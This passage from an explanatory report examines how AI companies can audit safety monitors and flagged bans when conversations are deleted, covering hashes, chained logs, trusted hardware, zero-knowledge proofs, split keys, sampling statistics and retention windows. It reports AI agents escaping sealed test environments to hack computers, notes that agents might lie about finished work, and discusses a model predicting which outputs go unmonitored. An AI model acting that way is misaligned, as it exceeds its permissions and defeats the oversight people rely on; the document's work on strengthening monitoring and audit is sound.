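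| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Counting the default decisions as moderation errors would make the platforms appear wrong in 88% of cases. They were wrong in 59% of the cases where the centre saw the content. Even the 59% figure doesn't describe moderation in general, because people choose which decisions to dispute. At User Rights, another dispute body, 84.4% of concluded proceedings in 2025 went against the platform, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026).

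Default decisions were least common when the disputed post was still online. If a platform has refused to remove a post, the centre can read it by following the user's link. About a third of those disputes ended in a default decision, compared with about two-thirds of disputes over removed posts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review the content in fewer than 150.

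Deletion is only one possible reason for the missing content. Some platforms told the centre they couldn't locate it, and others sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. In 2025, YouTube refused to share content because it considered the centre's privacy safeguards inadequate, as Columbia Gorge News reported. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre and begun to send content.

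In the suspension cases it could review, the centre disagreed with the platform 35% of the time. If the same rate held for the suspensions it decided by default, nearly two-thirds of the users who won those cases had broken the rules. The reviewed cases may not be typical, but a default decision doesn't establish that a user was innocent. It makes the platform bear the consequences of missing evidence, much as the GDPR's accountability principle might for a company relying on an old flag.

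A similar rule for chatbot accounts would give AI companies a reason to keep the conversations behind their bans. That incentive is weak for social media platforms because the centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms often ignore them. If the decisions were binding, a platform would need to keep content for at least seven months, because users have six months to dispute a removed post or a suspended account and the platform then has 30 days to supply the content. A platform that erased everything after 30 days would lose most of these disputes by default.

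## Can cryptographic proofs or summaries replace the deleted content?

A company that erases a conversation can keep a short code that identifies the text, a mathematical proof of what the monitor calculated, or a summary. It can also keep an encrypted copy of the conversation. Only the encrypted copy lets someone decide years later whether a particular verdict was right, but a company that keeps one hasn't really deleted the content.

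### Checking a copy against a stored hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, often 32 bytes long. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. When a monitor returns a verdict, the software can hash the conversation and store the code in the log row. If the owner of account 58213 later produces a copy of the question about garden chemicals, an examiner hashes the copy and compares the two codes. A match shows the customer hasn't edited the text, so the company can't claim the original was worse.

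Nobody can calculate a text from its hash, but anyone with the hash can guess the text and check whether the guess produces the same hash. Suppose a log contains the hash of "What are the side effects of" followed by the name of a medicine. A thief who steals the log can hash this question for 20,000 medicines in less than a second on a laptop. If one of the hashes matches, the thief knows which medicine the user asked about, even though the company has deleted the question.

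To prevent this, the software adds a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. The thief would then have to guess the salt too, and a 32-byte salt has far too many possible values to try. This works only if the company keeps the salt away from the log. If the salt is in the same row, the thief can add it to each of the 20,000 questions. The company could send the salt to the user with the notice of the flag, then delete its own copy.

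A salted hash used in this way is a commitment, which ties the company to one text without revealing it. But a matching hash proves only that the copy is the text the software hashed. A faulty or dishonest program could hash one text and give the monitor another. The copy also has to be complete, and a user who saved only the visible chat won't have the developer's hidden instructions. If the software hashes each message separately, with its own salt, the user can prove the messages they have, but an examiner still won't see the rest.

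Commitments are useful only if somebody has kept a copy of the deleted content and wants to show it. A wrongly flagged customer might, but a user whose violation the monitor missed has no reason to. Commitments are better suited to businesses that store their own records, for example under Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which discusses how to check compliance with future treaties, suggests that data owners could keep their own logs and submit them on request. If the AI company had stored commitments, it could tell whether a business, such as a bank, had altered a conversation before handing it over.

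The paper also considers storing a small sample that a company can prove it chose at random, which would stop the company from keeping only the conversations where its monitor did well. The paper warns that this method is technically complex and would probably require someone to repeat the AI's computation exactly.

### Logs that reveal a missing row

Hashes can also protect the log itself. In a chained log, the software calculates each row's hash from that row's contents and the previous row's hash. If someone later changes or removes row 500, the hashes from that point on no longer match. Blockchains link their blocks in the same way, but a company can keep a chained log without one. Someone outside the company does need to hold copies of the hashes, because a company that controls the whole log could change row 500 and recalculate every later hash. If the company sends the latest hash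 to an auditor every day, the auditor will notice that the rewritten log doesn't match the hashes already received.

A hash tree makes it easier to check a single row. The software hashes the rows in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. In a log of a million rows, the company can prove that a customer's row belongs to the log by supplying about 20 other hashes, without showing the customer anyone else's row.

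A chained log would have made it much harder for the Massachusetts breath-test office to withhold its records of failed calibrations. If the office had regularly given the latest hash to the courts, defense lawyers could have seen that they hadn't received all the records.

But a chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, so they produced no flags to log, and the chain would have stayed intact throughout. A chain also protects entries from later changes whether or not they are true.

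Erasing a row on schedule would break the chain, so the company should put only commitments in the chain and store the rows elsewhere. To erase row 500, it deletes the row and its salt. The commitment remains as a meaningless code that still connects rows 499 and 501. An examiner can see that the row existed, but can't tell whether the company erased it on schedule or to hide a mistake unless the log also records the date and reason for each deletion.

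### Hardware that signs the verdict

Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that can certify which software is running inside it. The company loads the monitor into this area, and the processor hashes the program and the model. After the monitor reads a conversation, the processor uses a key protected by the chip to sign a statement containing these hashes, a hash of the conversation and the verdict. Anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. Years later, the statement can show that version 2.3 of the monitor, and not a substitute, gave this text a score of 0.81.

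Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this only shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. The examiner has to assume that nobody has stolen the manufacturer's keys, found a flaw in the chip's built-in software, or extracted secrets by measuring things like the chip's power use. The method also ties a company to certain graphics processors (GPUs) and excludes Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips.

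*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this hardware to zero data retention. Customers normally have no technical way to check that a monitor looks only for what the AI company says it does. In the paper's protocol, the customer and the AI company sign a plan that sets the scope of the monitoring. An open-source language model in a TEE carries out the plan and never evaluates queries outside it. Neither side can change the scope without the other signing again. This lets the customer verify the limits while the AI company receives the results it needs for safety.

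Because the classifier is open source, an examiner could obtain the same version years later and measure its error rates. The plan also records exactly what the monitor was supposed to look for. But under zero data retention, only the results remain. If the two sides learn in December that attackers had been using a new code word since March, they can sign a wider plan for future conversations but can't apply it to the deleted ones.

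### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights and expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. It then runs the model and produces a proof that every equation holds. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The prover turns the equations into polynomials so that the verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks one of *N* points at random, a false polynomial therefore passes with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which *N* is about 2^124 for most of these checks, so cheating has almost no chance of succeeding.

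Until recently, proofs for language models were far too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It estimates that another system, zkLLM, would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation, to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to check that a reply came from the model a provider claims to use, rather than from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens,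 whereas FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
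| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, a company whose monitor reads a million conversations of this length would pay $64,000 to prove every verdict, but only $128 to prove 2,000 flags. The proofs also take up more space than the deleted text. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token conversation is thousands of times larger than the conversation itself, which is only a few kilobytes.

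By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the word the model ranks highest after a given text. That is too little for a chatbot's answer but would be enough for a monitor that replies "flag" or "pass". However, the proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg notes that FlashProve's version picks a different word from the original in 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure is 13.7%. A company would therefore have to use the whole-number version as its monitor. Otherwise, some proofs would contradict the log, most likely when a score is close to the threshold.

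Checking a proof from Sable or Song's system requires the original prompt, so an examiner who has only the verdict after deletion could not use these proofs. A monitor's proof would have to hide the conversation while showing that the conversation matches the hash in the log. The extra work is probably small, since Solberg reports that proving one step of a common hash function, which covers 64 bytes, takes about three millionths of a second. But Sable would be unsuitable because its proofs reveal parts of the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model's weights.

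Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so people still have to compare them.

### Cheaper checks

Some methods reduce the computation needed by checking only part of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree, then reveals a few of them. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Song's system also checks random parts, and it works with the model exactly as the company runs it, with no need to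 convert it to whole numbers.

Spot checks work better for long answers than for short verdicts. At Song's default setting, a provider could skip or falsify just under half the computation and still pass the check. Song chose this limit to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly does not try to catch small changes to the output, which would include changing a verdict from "flag" to "pass".

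*TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using only 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But the examiner has to run the model again on the same text and compare the fingerprints, so the method works only if somebody has kept a copy of the text.

### A correct calculation can give a wrong verdict

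A flawless proof for account 58213 would establish that version 2.3 of the monitor gave the text with this hash a score of 0.81. The proof would be valid even though the score was a mistake, since the customer was asking about garden chemicals.

The same is true of a whole log. In the earlier example of a million interactions, a good monitor and a very poor one left identical logs. Even if the company attached a valid proof to every verdict in both logs, an examiner couldn't tell which log came from the good monitor.

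Proofs and signed statements can also show that a company didn't invent a flag against a critic, lower the threshold for one customer or secretly switch to a cheaper monitor. If Anthropic had been required to produce a proof or signed statement for every conversation, the missing ones could have exposed its inactive classifiers on the first day instead of after eleven months.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether an employer or a business partner could verify an AI's results while the underlying data stay confidential. It explains why correctness is harder to prove than execution. Checking an AI's draft assessment of whether an employee is fit for work takes a physician's judgment, and checking a drug designed by an AI takes a laboratory test. Deciding whether a conversation broke a policy also takes judgment, so somebody has to read the conversation before the company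 deletes it. Reviewers could label a random sample and add commitments to their labels to the chained log. An examiner could then calculate error rates from the labels and confirm that nobody had changed them, but would have to trust the reviewers' judgment.

### Encrypted copies and split keys

A company that wants to keep the content itself, but doesn't want its staff to read it, can encrypt it and divide the key among several people. Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the point (1, 10) to the customer, (2, 13) to an independent auditor and (3, 16) to its own security team. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One point alone is useless, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. (Real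 systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents even partial guesses.)

With this arrangement, the auditor could read a conversation with the company's help if the customer was a suspect and refused to cooperate, or with the customer's help if the company had something to hide. If the company used two shares and required both, either holder could block an investigation.

An examiner who has opened a conversation can re-read it, run a newer monitor on it or investigate the model's behaviour. If the company also encrypts a random sample of unflagged traffic, the examiner can count what the original monitor missed in that sample. But any two holders could also open conversations improperly, and a court could order them to open conversations for a lawsuit.

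To delete the content, the holders destroy their shares of the key. This is convenient when copies exist in many backups, because they are all unreadable without the key. In the example, destroying one share isn't enough, since the other two can still recover the key. Deletion also fails if someone has already stolen the key or later breaks the encryption.

### Are hashes and encrypted copies personal data?

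The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026, after publishing a draft in 2025. The guidelines set out how the GDPR applies to several of the techniques above. They only partly cover chains that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that its safeguards could be useful for any blockchain.

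According to the guidelines, encrypted personal data and salted hashes are still personal data. An unsalted hash is generally not secure enough for a public blockchain. Once the company deletes the salt, no one should be able to link a salted hash to the original text. The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing however much computing power an attacker has. If the company deletes the original data and the secret value needed to check such a commitment, no one can use what remains to recover or recognise the data.

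Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU considered comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. The agency passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names that only the agency could match to people. The Court held that such pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying the people. But they remained personal data for the agency, which should have told people when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive them.

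The case arose under the EU institutions' own version of the GDPR, which defines personal data in the same way. So if an AI company sent an auditor a log with codes instead of account numbers, the log might not be personal data for the auditor. The company would still have to comply with the GDPR and tell its users who receives their data. Sending conversations would be riskier, since people often identify themselves in the text.

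The status of the hash matters little for an ordinary verdict-only record, because the row already contains an account number. It matters more when a company removes the account number to keep the verdict indefinitely for statistics. If the company still has the salt, anyone there who finds or guesses the text could link the row to that conversation again, so the company should delete the salt along with the account number.

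### Summaries in place of conversations

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to its staff. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups the answers to open questions by similarity, and Claude writes a name and description for each group. The software then drops groups that include too few conversations or accounts.

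In a pilot that began in February 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR used the tool to study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the researchers chose the questions and tested them on a public collection of chats. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 consumer conversations for each group and gave the researchers only the counts and descriptions. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they could link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

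The pilot shows that outsiders can study conversations they never see, but the method is poorly suited to auditing a monitor. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a violation, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 violations. These would probably cover many different subjects, so most might be lost when the software drops or merges small groups. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially to protect privacy. It also removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, which would be particularly useful to an auditor looking for violations the monitor missed.

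The descriptions can also mislead. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to exaggerate problems and will find a fault in every conversation if asked to. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how often harm occurs. Multiple-choice questions are better for counting, but the answers still depend on the judgment of a model that may make the same mistakes as the monitor.

Once the conversations are deleted, nobody can ask new questions about them. For example, engineers can't use a March summary of users' tasks to check whether those users were using a code word that the engineers learned about in December. The original questions may also be badly worded. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. A company that still has the conversations can correct the wording and run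 the question again.

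## How much evidence would have to be kept, and for how long?

An examiner can't use a proof or a summary to count what a monitor missed. Somebody has to read some of the original conversations, so the company has to decide how many to keep and for how long. A few thousand are enough to show that a monitor has become much worse. But a small random sample would probably leave out a rare incident, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's computer.

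### Reading 3,000 conversations out of a million

In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 2,000 of one million interactions. The company could keep a random sample of 3,000 of the other 998,000 and delete the rest. If the monitor missed 100 violations (case A), the sample would contain 0.3 of them on average, and about three times in four it would contain none. If the monitor missed 4,100 (case C), the sample would contain about 12 on average. The actual number might be 7 or 18, but the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart, even though the monitor's verdicts were identical in both.

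Suppose reviewers read all 3,000 and find no violations. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations were a violation, each random pick would have a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 3,000 were harmless would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, which means fewer than about 1,000 misses. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate this limit. If a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the upper limit for the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

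That limit is quite loose. The monitor in case A caught 900 violations, and the limit allows up to 1,000 misses, so its sensitivity could be as low as 47%. Its true sensitivity is 90%. A tighter estimate requires a much larger sample. Reviewers who read 50,000 unflagged conversations in case A should expect to find five misses. If they did, they could say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed no more than about 210 violations in total, which would put its sensitivity at 81% or higher.

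Precision depends on the number of conversations sampled and hardly at all on their share of traffic. A service with a billion interactions could also use 3,000 conversations to show that its miss rate was below 0.1%, although 0.1% of its interactions would be a million misses.

Reading the sample may be harder than storing it. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 cases a week from monitoring of internal AI use, and at that pace 3,000 conversations would take more than a year. An AI model could read them in a day but might miss the same violations as the monitor. Human reviewers also miss violations, and if they recognise 80% of them, finding none in 3,000 conversations lowers the limit only to 0.125%.

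### Sampling near the threshold

If a company keeps the scores of unflagged conversations, it can sample more heavily where misses are most likely. Suppose the flagging threshold is 0.80 and 10,000 unflagged conversations scored 0.50 or more. In case A, 80 of the 100 misses are among them. Case C adds 4,000 requests in a new coded language, all with low scores. The company still keeps 3,000 conversations, but it samples those that scored 0.50 or more at a higher rate than the rest.

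| Score | Unflagged conversations | Sample | Misses in the sample, case A | Misses in the sample, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 16 |
| Below 0.50 | 988,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 4 |

Each sampled conversation in the upper group represents five, so 16 misses imply 80. Each one in the lower group represents 988, so 4 misses imply about 4,000. In case A, an ordinary random sample would have contained 0.3 misses on average, far too few to estimate how many there were.

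The disadvantage is a weaker check on low scores. If reviewers find no violations among the 1,000 low-scoring conversations, then by the rule of three, there could still be nearly 3,000 misses among low scores. A company that sampled all 3,000 conversations from near the threshold would find about 24 misses in either case and would never see the coded requests.

The log should also record how likely the software was to pick each conversation, because an examiner will need that probability to do these calculations later. Sampling rates can vary widely. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's monitors read 25% of one kind of internal traffic, 5% of another, and 0.2% or 0.02% of others. One problem found at the 0.02% rate represents about 5,000 problems in the full traffic.

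Anthropic admits that an AI model could in principle predict some of what its monitoring leaves out. thezvi argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have some small chance of being selected for monitoring. The same rule would suit the choice of which conversations to keep, because a model or user who knew which ones the company never kept could misbehave in those.

### Why a sample seldom contains a rare incident

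If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of the transcripts in its July search, it would have had only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of keeping any of the six harmful runs. To be 95% sure of keeping at least one, it would have had to keep 39% of the transcripts. Even then, it would probably have lost the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack that worried it most, because that attack was a single run. For a 90% chance of preserving evidence of all three incidents, it would have had to keep about 95% of the transcripts.

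The software would also have to sample whole runs rather than individual requests. Anthropic reports that the harmful runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a run consisted of 500 requests and the software kept a random 1% of requests, an investigator would have about five requests from that run. They might include the break-in but not the reasoning that led to it.

Choosing transcripts by what the agent did works much better than choosing at random. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search picked out the transcripts with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total, and these included all four known incidents. A random 2% would have had an 11% chance of including at least one of the six runs from July.

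A company could apply such a rule before deleting anything, but it would have to know what to look for. Anthropic wrote its rule after learning that agents had reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed. Other misbehaviour, such as lying to a user about finished work, might leave no web address for the scan to find.

### How long problems stay hidden

The table shows how much of the evidence would have survived in four cases at Anthropic if the company had deleted everything on a fixed schedule and stopped when it discovered the problem.

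| Problem | Age of the oldest evidence at discovery | 30-day window | Six-month window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors used models without permission | Several weeks | Most or all | All | All |
| First of the hacking incidents found in July 2026 | About three months | None | All | All |
| Hacking incident of January 2026 | About seven months | None | None | All |
| Biological-weapons classifiers not running on contractors' traffic | Up to eleven months | About the last month | About the last six months | All |

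In the first case, described by The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The company learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026.

The classifier fault affected about 133 million exchanges. If the traffic was steady, keeping records for 30 days would have left about 12 million of them to check, and keeping records for six months would have left about 73 million. The EU AI Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading, so the rule may not cover an AI agent that trades shares.

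Some agent software deletes records much sooner. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code deletes runtime logs, which track each stage of a run, once they are more than 24 hours old. Session transcripts, which include the agent's reasoning and tool use, are separate files and the richest source for an investigator.

Four cases from one company can't establish how long faults usually last, and they probably make the delays look too short. Anthropic started its July search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident two days earlier. Without that prompt, the evidence would have been older by the time anyone looked. Any company's own figures are also biased toward short delays. If it deletes transcripts after six months, it can hardly discover a seven-month-old incident by reading them, so six months will tend to look long enough from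 its records.

At least one other fault seems to have lasted longer. Anthropic tries to filter certain transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company admits that the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

Two years of full retention would have covered all four cases in the table, but a company can also look for faults sooner. A weekly seeded test from a contractor's account would probably have exposed the inactive classifiers within days, while every affected conversation was still within a 30-day retention window. Frequent tests don't reduce users' privacy, but they can't fully replace real content from earlier months.

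### A graded design

Ezell and colleagues proposed storing complete agent logs for an initial period, extending that period for investigations, and keeping logs longer for riskier uses. A company could also keep a random sample and set a different limit for each kind of material. The periods below are illustrative and assume a service with a million interactions a month.

| Material | How much | How long | Who can open it |
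|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations and agent runs | Everything, where contracts allow | 30 days | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after an alert |
| Unflagged sample | 3,000 a month, with extra near the threshold | 12 months | The company and an independent reviewer acting together |
| Flagged content | Everything, until a reviewer clears it | As long as the flag can count against the user, up to two years | Approved reviewers, and the user in a dispute |
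| The company's own tests | Everything | Two years | Safety staff and outside investigators |
| Content under a hold | Only the affected dates, versions and accounts | 90 days, renewable for a stated reason | The investigators |

Keeping the sample for twelve months would just cover the longest delay in the previous table. It would also let reviewers go back to March's conversations when they learn about a new code word in December. The company should encrypt the sample and split the key so that its own staff can't browse it.

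Parts of this design already exist. Under one version of its Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. But people can't read the content unless the law requires it, so nobody can routinely check the automated reviewer's judgement against the text.

A company's policy should list in advance the events that suspend deletion. These could include a failed seeded test, a sudden change in the flag rate, a user's appeal, or a similar incident at another company. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days but suspended deletion on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, it would have kept all transcripts from the previous 30 days. Suspending deletion only after finding an incident would lose the transcripts deleted during the days or weeks of searching.

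A hold also needs an end date, because staff have little reason to lift it once they have moved on to other work. American law offers a model. OpenAI (2024) commits in its law enforcement policy to preserving user data for up to 90 days after a valid government request, and for another 90 if the government asks for an extension. A company could require its own investigators to renew a hold in the same way.

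Whoever keeps the records also has to prevent changes to them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* explains that American broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original. Those rules cover a firm's books, but whether they cover an AI agent's prompts and reasoning is unsettled. The paper also warns that a record the agent can rewrite is only the agent's own account of events. OpenClaw keeps its files in the user's home directory, and a transcript there is weak evidence if the agent can edit files in that directory. Storage that nobody can overwrite would make it harder to delete customers' content on time, so an audit trail, or encryption with a key the company can destroy, would fit this design better.

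The independent reviewer would check that the software chose the sample at random, label the conversations without seeing the monitor's scores, and publish the error rates. The review should follow a fixed timetable, because a right to inspect records is of limited use if nobody exercises it before the records are deleted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August 2026 that the trust had not asked for one.

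### What keeping content costs

Every stored conversation could be stolen. The service with a million interactions a month would hold 24 million at any time if it kept everything for two years. If it flagged 2,000 a month, the graded design would reduce this to about 1.08 million: the latest month in full, 33,000 older conversations from the sample and at most 46,000 older flagged ones. Tests and holds would add to this. The 30-day store makes up more than nine-tenths of the total. Without it, the service would hold only the sample and the flagged content, about 84,000 conversations.

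Removing names from stored evidence reduces the harm from a theft but does not eliminate it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes or combined people's data.

Encryption and a strict access policy don't stop a court from ordering the company to open the sample, as the New York Times' case against OpenAI suggests. Governments can also extend a short retention window for a particular person by sending a preservation request before the content expires. A smaller archive reduces this risk for most users, but it doesn't protect those whose conversations are in it.

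Nearly all of those users would have done nothing wrong. With extra sampling near the threshold, as in the table of scores above, a year of monthly samples in case A would contain 36,000 conversations but only about 190 violations. The reviewers might also come across an affair, an illness or a tax problem unrelated to the monitor. The company should therefore forbid them to use the sample against anyone, with a narrow exception for immediate danger to life. Some violators would go unpunished, but this rule would prevent the audit from becoming a second, random form of surveillance.

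Some people may ask less if their conversations are kept. Someone with suicidal thoughts or an abusive partner might not type a question if there were even a small chance that a stranger would read it a year later. This effect would be hard to measure because questions that people never ask leave no record. Businesses can explain their objections more openly. OpenAI argues that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security duties or their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI benefits commercially from offering an alternative, but the banks and law firms that Anthropic consulted raised similar objections.

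### The case for deleting everything

Someone who favours complete deletion can agree that monitors need checking but argue that companies should check them before deleting the evidence. Reviewers could read 3,000 random conversations on the day they arrive, record whether each was a violation, and erase the text that evening. Companies could still calculate the miss rate from the labels years later. Live monitors could stop dangerous agents during a run, seeded tests could expose broken monitors, and engineers could retest a preserved monitor on conversations written by paid volunteers.

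The record of 2026 partly supports this argument. The transcripts that proved valuable at Anthropic came from its own tests and from contractors, not from customers, and a random sample of customer traffic would seldom contain a comparable incident. But the privacy risk starts as soon as the company stores a conversation. Deleting the text removes that risk, whereas any promise about who may read it depends on future managers, judges and governments.

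This argument is persuasive for most unflagged conversations, so the graded design deletes 99.7% of them after 30 days. The argument for also deleting the sample at 30 days is weaker, because a label reflects only what the reviewer understood at the time. If reviewers marked a message as harmless in March and engineers learn in December that it contained a code word, the old miss rate is wrong and nobody can correct it. A company that rarely changes its policies and faces few determined attackers may reasonably accept that risk. For a company whose models could help someone build a biological weapon, a few thousand sealed conversations seem worth keeping.

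Deleting all the evidence is hardest to defend when a flag has led to someone losing their account. The customer may not learn of the decision until weeks after the same-day review, when no evidence is left to support an appeal.
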